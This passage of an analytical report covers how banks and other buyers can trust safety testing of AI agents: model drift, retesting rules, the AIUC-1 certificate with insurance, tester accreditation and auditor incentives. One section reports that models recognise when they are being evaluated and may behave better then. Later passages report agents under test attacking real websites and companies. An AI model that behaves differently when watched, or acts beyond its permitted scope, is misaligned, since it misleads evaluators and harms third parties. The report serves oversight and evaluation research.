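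Choosing a fixed version of a model prevents some unexpected changes, but the service around it can still vary. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not have. Providers could also identify model versions more reliably. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a digital fingerprint computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the model is identical.

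In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes. They sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each of which provides one model through one service. They recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens in the reply and looked for sudden, lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three involved models whose weights are public, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The companies that replied would not share details, so nobody outside knows how many of these changes affected safety.

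Openly replacing a model can also change the results a great deal. In one set of trials in *SINGED*, an agent failed 17 times out of 18 with MiniMax M2.5, but never in 18 trials with its successor, M3. A newer model is not always safer, though, so an old report could either overstate or understate how often the agent fails. *AI Assurance* (2026), a practitioner's guide, says that changing the model and the prompt together is riskiest. It recommends testing each change separately and then both together, because otherwise the vendor cannot tell which one caused a new fault.

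A new failure doesn't always mean that something has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small trial in which code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the service changed silently, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the failure. An agent can also become less secure without changing, if somebody discovers a new attack.

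### Expiry dates, triggers and monitoring

A standard could deal with these changes in three ways, each of which would miss something.

| Rule | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The result expires on a fixed date | Any change that the next test covers, including new attacks | Everything that happens before that date |
| Certain changes require a new test | A new model, prompt, document store, tool or filter | Unannounced updates, new attacks and changes in how customers behave |
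| The vendor monitors the agent continuously | Sudden shifts in whatever it measures | Rare failures, and wrong answers that nobody notices |

Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one during a 12-month certificate is 1 − e^(−0.86), or about 58 per cent. Over three months, the interval between tests under the private certificate AIUC-1, the chance is about 19 per cent. The risk would be lower for a service that keeps its versions stable and higher for one whose vendor often edits the prompt. Retesting on a fixed date also wastes money when nothing has changed.

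Triggers focus effort on what has changed, but somebody has to define them. Abraham and Bucknall propose three: a large change in abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a smaller drift in behaviour would require the developer to update its documents, and a new prompt, filter or tool would require disclosure. For the bank's agent, disclosing a new payment tool would not be enough, given how tools affected the agents that Lee and colleagues tested. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the software coordinating them change. Some of the questions used to measure drift need to stay secret, as with benchmarks.

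Vendors can use monitoring to decide when to look more closely. The single-letter method would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach on one popular gateway supply the probabilities it needs. The method also does not show whether a change is good or bad, and would not detect a new attack.

*RADE* (2026) recommends checking for changes in behaviour by running each new version on a permanent set of cases and a set of fresh ones. The tester then calculates the drift, which is the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or calling for human help. If 40 of the bank's 2,000 stored messages have a different outcome, the drift is 2 per cent. Somebody must read those 40 cases, because some may be improvements. The tester should also run the old version twice, since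 two runs may differ by 1 per cent without any update. The measure has a serious limitation, because an agent that used to state the correct fee and now states the wrong one has "answered" both times. The tester therefore has to grade the content of the answers too.

The grader must stay the same when comparing versions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that different wordings of the grader's instructions moved one model's measured rate of harmful replies from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent. If a vendor updated its grader and its agent together, a shift like this could look like a safety problem in the agent, or hide a real one.

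The most practical rule probably combines all three methods. Lightweight monitoring would run continuously, any change to the model, tools or permissions would trigger a targeted test, and a new search for attacks would begin on a fixed date even if nobody had reported a change.

### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that the agent behaves in a test as it would with a customer, but some models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind each record was. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude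 Opus 4.6 highest. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each did better than their predecessors, and developers have since released stronger models.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider unprompted whether it is being tested, or may not change its behaviour if it does. Some models do say that they suspect a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such statements rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was aligned with its developer's intentions, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

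Evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which compliance rates differed by more than 1 per cent between the two settings for only five of 25 models. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that spoken awareness had little effect on behaviour. These studies used only English. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that developers are losing the ability to see how models act when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, tells NPR that results are hard to extend beyond the test setting. He still sees strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

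Even a modest effect could matter to the bank. Suppose an agent recognises 80 per cent of test messages as tests and never fails on those, but fails on 1 per cent of all other messages. A test of 5,000 messages would show about 10 failures, or 0.2 per cent, when the failure rate with real customers is 1 per cent. Increasing the test to 50,000 messages would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.2 per cent.

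The bank can make its test harder to recognise by using past enquiries with the names changed and running the agent in its normal software. A customer called "Test User 7" would make the test obvious. The tester can then measure how easily the model distinguishes these cases from real ones, as Li and colleagues did. The real records need to come from the same family of models, because Li and colleagues found that a model's writing style also affects how realistic a record looks.

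A tester with access to the model's internals can also suppress the signals associated with recognising a test. Several studies that Li and colleagues cite found such signals, and changed models' safety behaviour by strengthening or suppressing them. If an agent becomes less safe when the tester suppresses these signals, its ordinary test score is probably too favourable. But the vendor rarely has this access, and suppressing the signals might affect other behaviour too.

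A supervised trial with real customers does not need such access. The bank's staff could check 1,000 replies before sending them and compare the failure rate with the one in the report. If they found ten failures where the report implied two, that would be a strong warning. But a trial of that size would miss most rare failures, and customers who know staff are reading their messages may behave differently.

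## How does a private certificate backed by insurance work?

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents that requires new tests every three months, so a certificate never depends on a single old result. A certified vendor can also buy insurance against its agent's failures, which should give the insurer a reason to measure those failures accurately. The tests address the bank's concerns more directly than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does. But the standard sets no pass mark, and the company that runs the tests appears to bear little of the insured loss.

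That company is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Fortune (2025). It writes the standard, tests the agents and issues the certificates.

### What the standard asks for

AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response reproduces the text released on 15 July 2026, which has 51 active requirements in six domains.

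| Domain | One of its requirements | What it could mean for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Keep each customer's data separate | The retailer's records never reach the bank |
| Security | Test resistance to attack every quarter | Testers pose as bank inspectors |
| Safety | Prevent replies outside the agent's job | The retailer's agent gives no health advice |
| Reliability | Restrict unsafe tool calls | The refund tool rejects a payment of £101 |
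| Accountability | Name someone to approve important changes | A manager signs off a new system prompt |
| Society | Prevent catastrophic misuse | The agent refuses to help make a nerve agent |

AIUC's example of a risk is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The vendor would show its controls limiting the agent to approved tools, its caps on payments and its records of tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent pay when it should not. The report would give the criteria for passing, the faults found, the repairs and the remaining risk. The organisation using the agent would decide whether that risk was acceptable.

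AIUC selects the requirements for each agent according to what the agent can do, how the vendor built it and where it will work. An agent that writes no software, for example, could presumably skip the rules on secure code. Some requirements are optional, including the one on flagging high-risk replies for human review, so a hospital that relies on a nurse to catch errors should check that the vendor chose that one.

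The vendor also has a lot of control over the scope. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data to put forward. The vendor also writes its own list of risks, which one of the quarterly tests draws on. If "misses an urgent symptom" is not on the list, the hospital may get a certificate that does not cover that risk. A buyer with enough bargaining power could ask the vendor to add the buyer's rules to the list before testing begins.

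### From first meeting to certificate

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) says that the assessment takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Schellman is an American audit firm and the first that AIUC authorised. Together with AIUC's filing, its account gives these steps:

1. The vendor defines which agents the assessment will cover, typically starting with the riskiest.
2. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's policies, safeguards and testing.
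3. AIUC helps the vendor close those gaps.
4. AIUC tests the agent for invented facts, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and weakness under attack.
5. An outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms.
6. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

Auditors can review the agent's working code, settings and logs as well as policy documents, according to Sensiba (2026), a Californian accounting firm. Sensiba gained full accreditation in November 2026, after AIUC observed its audit of Cresta, a customer-service platform. The standards body BSI also offers the audit of operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Outside bodies such as UKAS accredit BSI for its ISO/IEC 42001 work, while AIUC is the accreditation body for AIUC-1.

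Certified companies include the voice-agent company ElevenLabs, the image generator Recraft (2025), the automation company UiPath, and Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to auditors. The finance platform BlackLine earned its certificate in November 2026, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. Buyers can look for the certificate in a public registry run by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance (2026). The registry lists Ada, whose customer-service agents resemble the one in the running example.

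In October 2026, the American accountants' institute, AICPA, announced a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a common audit report on how a service company protects its customers' data (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*).

A certificate lasts 12 months if the agent passes its quarterly tests, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Mindgard has a commercial interest because it sells AI security testing. Mindgard found no published rule on what happens after a failed re-test, such as how long the vendor has to fix the fault. The bank's contract should therefore require the vendor to report a failure at once.

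AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. It added controls for voice agents in January 2026. Under the quarterly schedule, the July text was due for revision in October. Two valid certificates may therefore refer to different requirements. AIUC recommends that an assurance record name the version of the criteria and the date and scope of the tests.

Between tests, the vendor must have a named person approve important changes, such as a new model. For other changes, AIUC gives a 10 per cent shift in test performance as an example of a threshold for approval. A change that cut an agent's pass rate from 99 to 91 per cent would fall below that threshold, even though the agent would fail nine times as often.

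### Who tests, and who sees the results

Under the standard, vendors appoint "expert third parties" to test for harmful replies, replies outside the agent's job, invented facts, unsafe tool calls and any risks the vendor has listed itself. In practice AIUC runs these technical tests, as AIUC, Schellman (2026) and Sensiba all say, although Mindgard assigns them to the auditor.

Mindgard also says that agents face more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios. That was roughly true of ElevenLabs, whose agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but UiPath reports only "2000+" evaluations for a group of three products. The July text requires no particular number of tests and sets no maximum failure rate, so two certified agents could have passed tests of very different difficulty.

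The standard also does not require vendors to publish results. It calls for restricted access to their records of adversarial tests, which is reasonable because a list of successful attacks would help a thief. The number of failures would reveal little, but UiPath's announcement does not include it. The bank has to ask for the report and may have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read it.

### What a clean run would tell the bank

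Suppose the support agent takes as many tests as ElevenLabs' agents and passes them all. If the cases are independent, the rule for clean runs (divide 3 by the number of tests) gives these upper limits on its failure rate.

| Clean run | Tests | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 risk categories together | 5,835 | 0.05 per cent |
| One category, if the tests are evenly divided | About 417 | 0.7 per cent |
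| One category over four quarters, with new cases and an unchanged agent | About 1,668 | 0.18 per cent |

The bank cares most about the second row, because a good record on offensive language does not protect account balances. Even 0.7 per cent may be too optimistic because, as Mindgard explains, the 5,000 scenarios include many versions of the same attack and so count as fewer than 5,000 independent tests.

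The limit also applies only to attacks like those in AIUC's collection. If 0.7 per cent of such attacks worked, a thief who made 500 independent attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. A test with no successful attacks would therefore rule out an agent that falls for common tricks, but a thief who kept trying might still succeed.

A provider's certificate also would not show how the agent behaves at a particular bank. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certificates held by a provider "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a bank has configured and controlled its own use properly. It recommends that each bank check its own set-up and stay accountable for it. This is a fair account of what a certificate can do, and it is more modest than what some certified companies say. Fieldguide's announcement, for example, quotes an AIUC co-founder saying that auditors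 can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy".

### How a loss could improve the testing

An insurer sets a price, called the premium, by estimating how often it will have to pay and how much. In simplified form:

premium = (chance of a claim × average claim) ÷ (1 − share kept for costs and profit)

Suppose the vendor's agent has a 2 per cent chance of causing a £500,000 claim in a year, and the insurer keeps 40 per cent of the premium. The expected claim is £10,000, so the premium is about £16,700. If the vendor halves the risk and a test confirms it, the premium falls to about £8,300. The vendor therefore saves money by fixing the agent. The insurer has a reason to test well, because if it mistook the riskier agent for the safer one, it would collect £8,300 and pay out £10,000 on average, before expenses.

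AIUC intends its tests to play this role. ElevenLabs, which Mindgard says bought the first policy, says the tests produce the risk profiles that insurers need. To check whether this works, a bank could ask the vendor how much the test results changed its premium.

The mechanism rewards accurate measurement more directly than safety. An insurer can profit from an agent with a 10 per cent chance of a claim if it charges about £83,000, so an insured agent is not necessarily safe. The insurer also counts only losses that lead to claims. A customer who wrongly loses a £40 refund will seldom sue, so thousands of such errors might barely affect the premium.

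A warranty is a simpler arrangement in which the vendor promises to compensate the bank if the agent breaks a stated rule, such as revealing one customer's balance to another. The promise creates a similar incentive, but it is worth only what the vendor can afford to pay. Insurance can back the promise if the policy covers the same failures.

### Too few claims to set a price

Car insurers can set prices from millions of past accidents, but AI insurers have very little claims data. Even Armilla AI, an early specialist, launched its separate AI liability policy only in April 2025. Suppose an insurer covers 100 agents for a year and receives no claims. By the rule for clean runs, the yearly chance of a claim could still be as high as 3 per cent. If the average claim is £500,000, the right price before expenses could range from almost nothing to £15,000 per agent.

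Waiting for more data helps less than it would with cars, because developers replace models so often that many past claims will concern agents no longer in use. Insurers therefore rely on tests and inherit the tests' weaknesses. Shared records would help, and AIUC proposes that financial institutions classify incidents and near misses in the same way, by cause, type of failure, consequence and time to detection. An insurer could then learn from a wrong payment that a clerk stopped in time, even though it never became a claim.

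### When many agents fail together

Insurance works best when losses are unrelated, because the premiums of the many customers who don't claim then cover the few who do. But agents built on the same model may all fail in the same week. Suppose an insurer covers 100 agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of a £1 million claim in a year. Its claims will average £1 million a year whether or not the failures are related. If they are unrelated, claims would rarely exceed a few million pounds in a year, but if all the agents fail together, the insurer could owe £100 million at once.

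If the agents fail independently, claims will exceed £5 million about once in 1,900 years. If they all share one fault and fail together, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £100 million in the other. An insurer with £5 million in reserve would survive almost any year in the first case, but would go bankrupt in the second as soon as the fault appeared.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let *n* be the number of agents, *p* the chance that each causes a claim, *S* the size of a claim, and ρ how closely the failures go together, from 0 to 1. The typical variation in the yearly total (its standard deviation) is:

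*S* × √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

The last bracket is the design effect that survey statisticians apply to similar test cases. For these 100 agents, the variation is about £1 million when ρ is 0, £3.3 million when it is only 0.1, and £9.9 million when it is 1. Adding customers does not solve the problem if they all use the same model.

AIUC acknowledges this risk. Its filing suggests that banks and regulators should track how many institutions share a model or agent platform, how much money each agent can move and how fast, and how long it takes to stop or reverse a mistake. A payment cap in the refund tool would help because it limits each retailer's loss even if the model fails at all of them.

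A shared test can cause the same trouble as a shared model. If AIUC's collection lacks a trick, every certified agent may be open to it, and every insurer that relied on the certificate will have set its price too low. AIUC warns that dependence on a few assurance providers or test methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". That warning also applies to AIUC-1, and more strongly as the certificate spreads.

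### Exclusions and caps

It is becoming less safe for a vendor to assume that its ordinary business insurance covers the agent. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for claims involving AI systems such as chatbots. Klaimee, a start-up that sells AI insurance, compares this to insurers removing cyber risks from existing policies about 20 years ago and then building a separate market for them.

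Armilla sells the kind of policy that would fill the gap. It is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of the insurers that back them. Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Pioneers* names the insurers as Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex. According to Beinsure, the policies cover financial losses from model errors, invented statements, declining performance and an agent's improper use of tools. Like AIUC, Armilla combines insurance with assessment, and it says that every policy includes an independent certification of the system.

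Insurers could still dispute which policy covers a loss. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* describes a package in which Chaucer's cyber policy covers losses from data breaches and a separate Armilla policy covers AI liability. If a thief persuades the bank's agent to reveal a balance, one insurer might call it a breach and the other a faulty reply, and the vendor could wait months while they argue. Before buying, the vendor should get written agreement on which policy covers a successful prompt injection.

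Armilla's package offers aggregate AI limits of $25 million or more for each organisation, so all the claims in a policy period draw on the same sum. If the vendor had 30 American buyers and a bad update cost each of them $2 million, the losses would total $60 million. A $25 million policy would cover about 42 per cent of that, and the buyers would have to pursue the vendor for the rest. AIUC's filing gives no limit for the cover linked to its certificate, so a buyer who hears a figure such as $50 million should ask to see it in the vendor's policy.

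### Who carries the risk?

AIUC gains when a vendor buys a certificate, and again if the vendor buys a policy. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. He also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC also helps the vendor close gaps before it tests the result, so it is partly checking its own advice.

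Some organisations involved with AIUC also have more than one role. UiPath holds a certificate and is a "Founding Technical Contributor" to the standard. Fieldguide holds a certificate and sells a platform that supports AIUC-1 audits. Companies that build agents probably make the requirements more practical by contributing to them, but they also have an interest in requirements they can meet.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business corrects the incentive, because AIUC would directly bear the losses on agents it certifies. This would be convincing if AIUC paid the claims, but Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It reportedly designs the policies, sets the prices and earns commission, while a licensed partner pays the claims. Mindgard says that Beazley has been named as one such partner. This is consistent with ElevenLabs' announcement,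 in which AIUC's chief executive says that "leading insurers" offer the cover.

The size of AIUC's stake would then depend on its commission. Suppose, with invented figures, that it earns £3,000 on a £16,700 policy, plus a £1,000 bonus if the year's claims are low. A £500,000 claim would cost the insurer £500,000 and AIUC its £1,000 bonus. If a certificate brought in £20,000 in fees, one extra certificate would make up for 20 lost bonuses. AIUC would also suffer if a run of claims damaged its reputation or led the insurer to withdraw, but that penalty is slower and weaker than paying the claims, and it would come after AIUC had collected its fees.

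The insurer that pays has a much stronger reason to want good tests. It can have another firm repeat some of AIUC's work, demand harder tests or refuse to cover agents it distrusts. It can also protect itself with exclusions and a low cap, which would not help the bank. Before counting the insurance as evidence, the bank should find out which company pays the claims, what share AIUC bears, and whether the insurer has ever checked the tests itself.

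## Who checks the testers, and who pays them?

An insurer that distrusts a test can pay another firm to repeat it. The bank, the retailer and the hospital usually have only the tester's report, so they need another reason to believe that the tester could find a serious fault and would report it. Laboratories in older industries show their skill by measuring samples whose contents somebody else knows. AI testers are rarely checked this way, although the first accreditation schemes for them now exist. Honesty is harder to ensure than skill, because the company under test usually chooses the tester and decides what the tester may see.

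### How laboratories show that they are competent

Accredited testing laboratories, including the one that tests the kettle, generally work to ISO/IEC 17025, which requires them to employ people who can carry out each method, trace their instruments' readings to recognised references, state how uncertain their results are, and protect their staff from commercial pressure. Accreditation covers only named tests, so a laboratory approved to measure a kettle's leakage current still needs separate approval to check its plastic for lead.

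A laboratory can follow its procedures and still get the wrong answer, so ISO/IEC 17025 also expects it to compare its results with other laboratories' where it can. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories, which report back without seeing one another's results. The organiser often converts each result into a score:

*z* = (*x* − *X*) ÷ σ

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and σ is the spread the organiser considers tolerable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more in either direction requires action. If a water sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 1, a laboratory that reports 13.5 scores 3.5 and has to find out what went wrong.

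An organiser could do much the same with the support agent by freezing a copy of it, with its model, prompt, documents and tools, planting 20 faults in the copy and sending it to ten testers. If one tester found 18 of the faults and another found 6, a bank would learn more from those results than from either firm's quality manual.

Comparing failure rates takes more care, because two equally good testers will get different results by chance. If the agent fails 2 per cent of the time and each tester draws its own 1,000 cases, their results will be within about 1.2 percentage points of each other in 95 per cent of comparisons. Chance could therefore easily explain results of 1.6 and 2.5 per cent, but results of 0.5 and 4 per cent would suggest that the testers had used different methods or graders. The organiser could reduce the chance variation by giving everyone the same cases, but the exercise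 would then not show whether the testers can write good ones.

### Joint tests by governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has run three exercises that resemble this. In the first, held in November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts when it should answer from a supplied text, and its performance in several languages. The participants found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results.

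Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025. Participants tested two models with public weights in ten languages, including French, Korean, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and had both people and a language model grade the replies. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the automatic grader's reliability also varied. The participants concluded that testers need translations that suit the local culture, stress-tested instructions for automatic graders, and clearer guidelines for human graders.

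The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led tests on cybersecurity. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and focused on problems with the testing methods, because they considered agent testing too new for the scores to mean much.

These exercises were useful practice, but they do not show which institutes test well. In the multilingual exercise, a gap between the Korean and Telugu results could have come from the model, the translation, the grader or the people running the test. The exercises also lacked an accepted value like the 10 micrograms in the water sample, so nobody could calculate how far each participant's result was from the correct one. Government specialists ran into these difficulties even while trying to agree on a method, so the bank should not expect comparable scores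 from two competing firms without a common protocol.

### Accreditation for people who check AI

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems, including requirements on what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. The general rules also forbid certifiers from consulting on systems they certify. UKAS can hold certifiers to both sets of rules, but a firm could meet ISO/IEC 42006 without employing anyone who can get an AI agent to reveal an account balance.

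In August 2026, CREST launched an accreditation aimed at that gap. CREST assesses a firm's expertise, methods, tools and quality controls, along with the evidence behind its conclusions (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). The firm must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) or apply for both together. The new accreditation covers testing of the prompt, data sources, memory, tools and connected systems as well as the model, so it suits the support agent better than one limited to model testing would. A separate CREST standard from July covers firms that use AI to do their testing. The two names are easy to confuse, so a buyer should check which one a firm holds.

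CREST's members asked for the accreditation scheme and helped write it. They know the work, but accreditation also helps them sell their services. It covers security, so the hospital would still need other evidence that a tester can recognise an urgent symptom.

The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance more generally.

| Model | What somebody checks | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
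|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | One person's skills and conduct | Firms can show that they employ qualified people | The necessary courses and qualifications barely exist |
| Process certification | One procedure, such as a bias audit | Customers know what they are buying | It is slow and expensive, and firms cannot easily update a certified method |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | Buyers in other countries may recognise it | Firms offer very different services, and few standards cover them |

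The government chose to start with the profession. A consortium would spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and working out what information testers need from their clients. The government expected auditing to be a sensible first speciality. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. The government cited Common Criteria, a scheme for computer security products, as an example of how long process certification can take. Approval under that scheme takes six months to a year on average.

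A code of ethics does not show that anybody can find a planted fault. Professional registration has one advantage that the other two models lack, though, because it stays with the person. A registered tester who could lose the right to practise has a reason to refuse when an employer asks for a kinder report.

### Testing without harming anyone

A competent tester must also keep the test contained. In 2026, misconfigured evaluations, some run by an outside tester, let AI agents reach real organisations that had not agreed to take part. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that agents being tested on their hacking ability attacked business and government websites.

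The support agent is less dangerous, but a careless test could still issue real refunds or message real patients. The tester should connect the refund tool to a dummy payment system, use invented customers and block every network address the test does not need. It should have written permission from everyone whose systems the test could reach, which may include the developer and the hosting company. A named person should watch the test and be able to stop it. Afterwards, the tester needs to store the successful attacks securely.

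An accreditation body can check some of this directly. It could ask the tester to run a harmless program that tries to contact an outside address, and see whether the attempt fails.

### Why a skilled tester may soften its findings

Suppose the vendor pays its tester £40,000 a year and would normally renew the contract for another four years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, it costs the tester £80,000 in expected revenue. The tester can avoid that loss without lying, by calling a serious fault "moderate" or by ending the search once it has found a few small ones.

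Access can have the same effect as money. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's legislature, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but developers give it access and free use of their models. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, NPR reports.

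Developers can also weaken a test by limiting the time testers have. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days but received four. The voluntary standard it follows suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit and disclosed the shortfall. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

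### The environmental auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from audits of factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain plants to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

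They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group went on hiring its own auditors. In the other, the researchers changed several things at once for two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers' readings.

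Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers' measurements put the share at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as if chosen to pass. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Those who worked under both arrangements in the same period were more truthful in the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' skill or character.

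The plants' emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Honest reports were useful because a regulator could act on them.

Because the plants were randomly assigned, the trial is much stronger evidence than a comparison of good and bad auditors would be. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without the central fund or the repeat measurements. Applying the result to AI also requires some caution. Smoke particles have a legal limit and an agreed method of measurement. An engineer could similarly recheck the payment log of the retailer's agent, but two honest testers may disagree about whether a reply amounts to medical advice. Gujarat's plants also had to accept an auditor by law, while most vendors can decline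 to be tested.

### What happened when bond issuers paid for ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P made the change. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

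Adding competitors did not help either, according to Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). As a third agency, Fitch, gained business, the two established agencies issued more favourable ratings that became worse at predicting defaults. Neither study was an experiment, so other changes in the bond market may explain part of the results. Together with the Gujarat evidence, though, they make it hard to believe that reputation alone will keep AI testers strict. More testers may even make testing less strict if each vendor can pick the most lenient one.

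### When a testing firm changes hands

A tester can also lose its independence when another company buys it. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI, Check Point to buy Lakera, and F5 to buy CalypsoAI. All four buyers sell security products. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes software that developers use to attack their own applications. Goodfire, an interpretability company that studies the inner workings of models, reportedly stayed independent. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

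A security company has a reason to emphasise faults that its own filter would fix. A developer that owns a tester may learn how to break its rivals' models, or may test applications built on its own models less strictly. These conflicts of interest don't prove that an acquired tester's results are wrong, and a large owner can pay for better staff and equipment. The bank should still ask who owns its tester, and its contract should require notice of any sale. The vendor also has reason to worry, because whoever buys the tester could acquire a list of successful attacks on the support agent.

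### The dispute of autumn 2026

These concerns became public in September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked several companies over the summer. Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. Neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release, according to NPR.

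On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations, published a letter that set out five conditions. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask developers to:

1. choose evaluators that they do not own, that have no other significant business with them and whose pay does not depend on the findings;
2. embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree;
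3. allow them to publish their methods and findings after a time-limited check for sensitive material, and to speak directly to the board;
4. protect them from lawsuits and loss of funding when a report is unflattering;
5. give them the access of a highly privileged employee, including private conversations with staff.

Accenture seems to fail the first condition. Some of the signatories lead organisations that do this kind of work, so they have an interest in more of it, but most of the conditions would also make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result. Four days later OpenAI published its own principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay protects users if a report describes a working attack, but a delay without a deadline could keep the report from them indefinitely.

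### The dismissals at OpenAI

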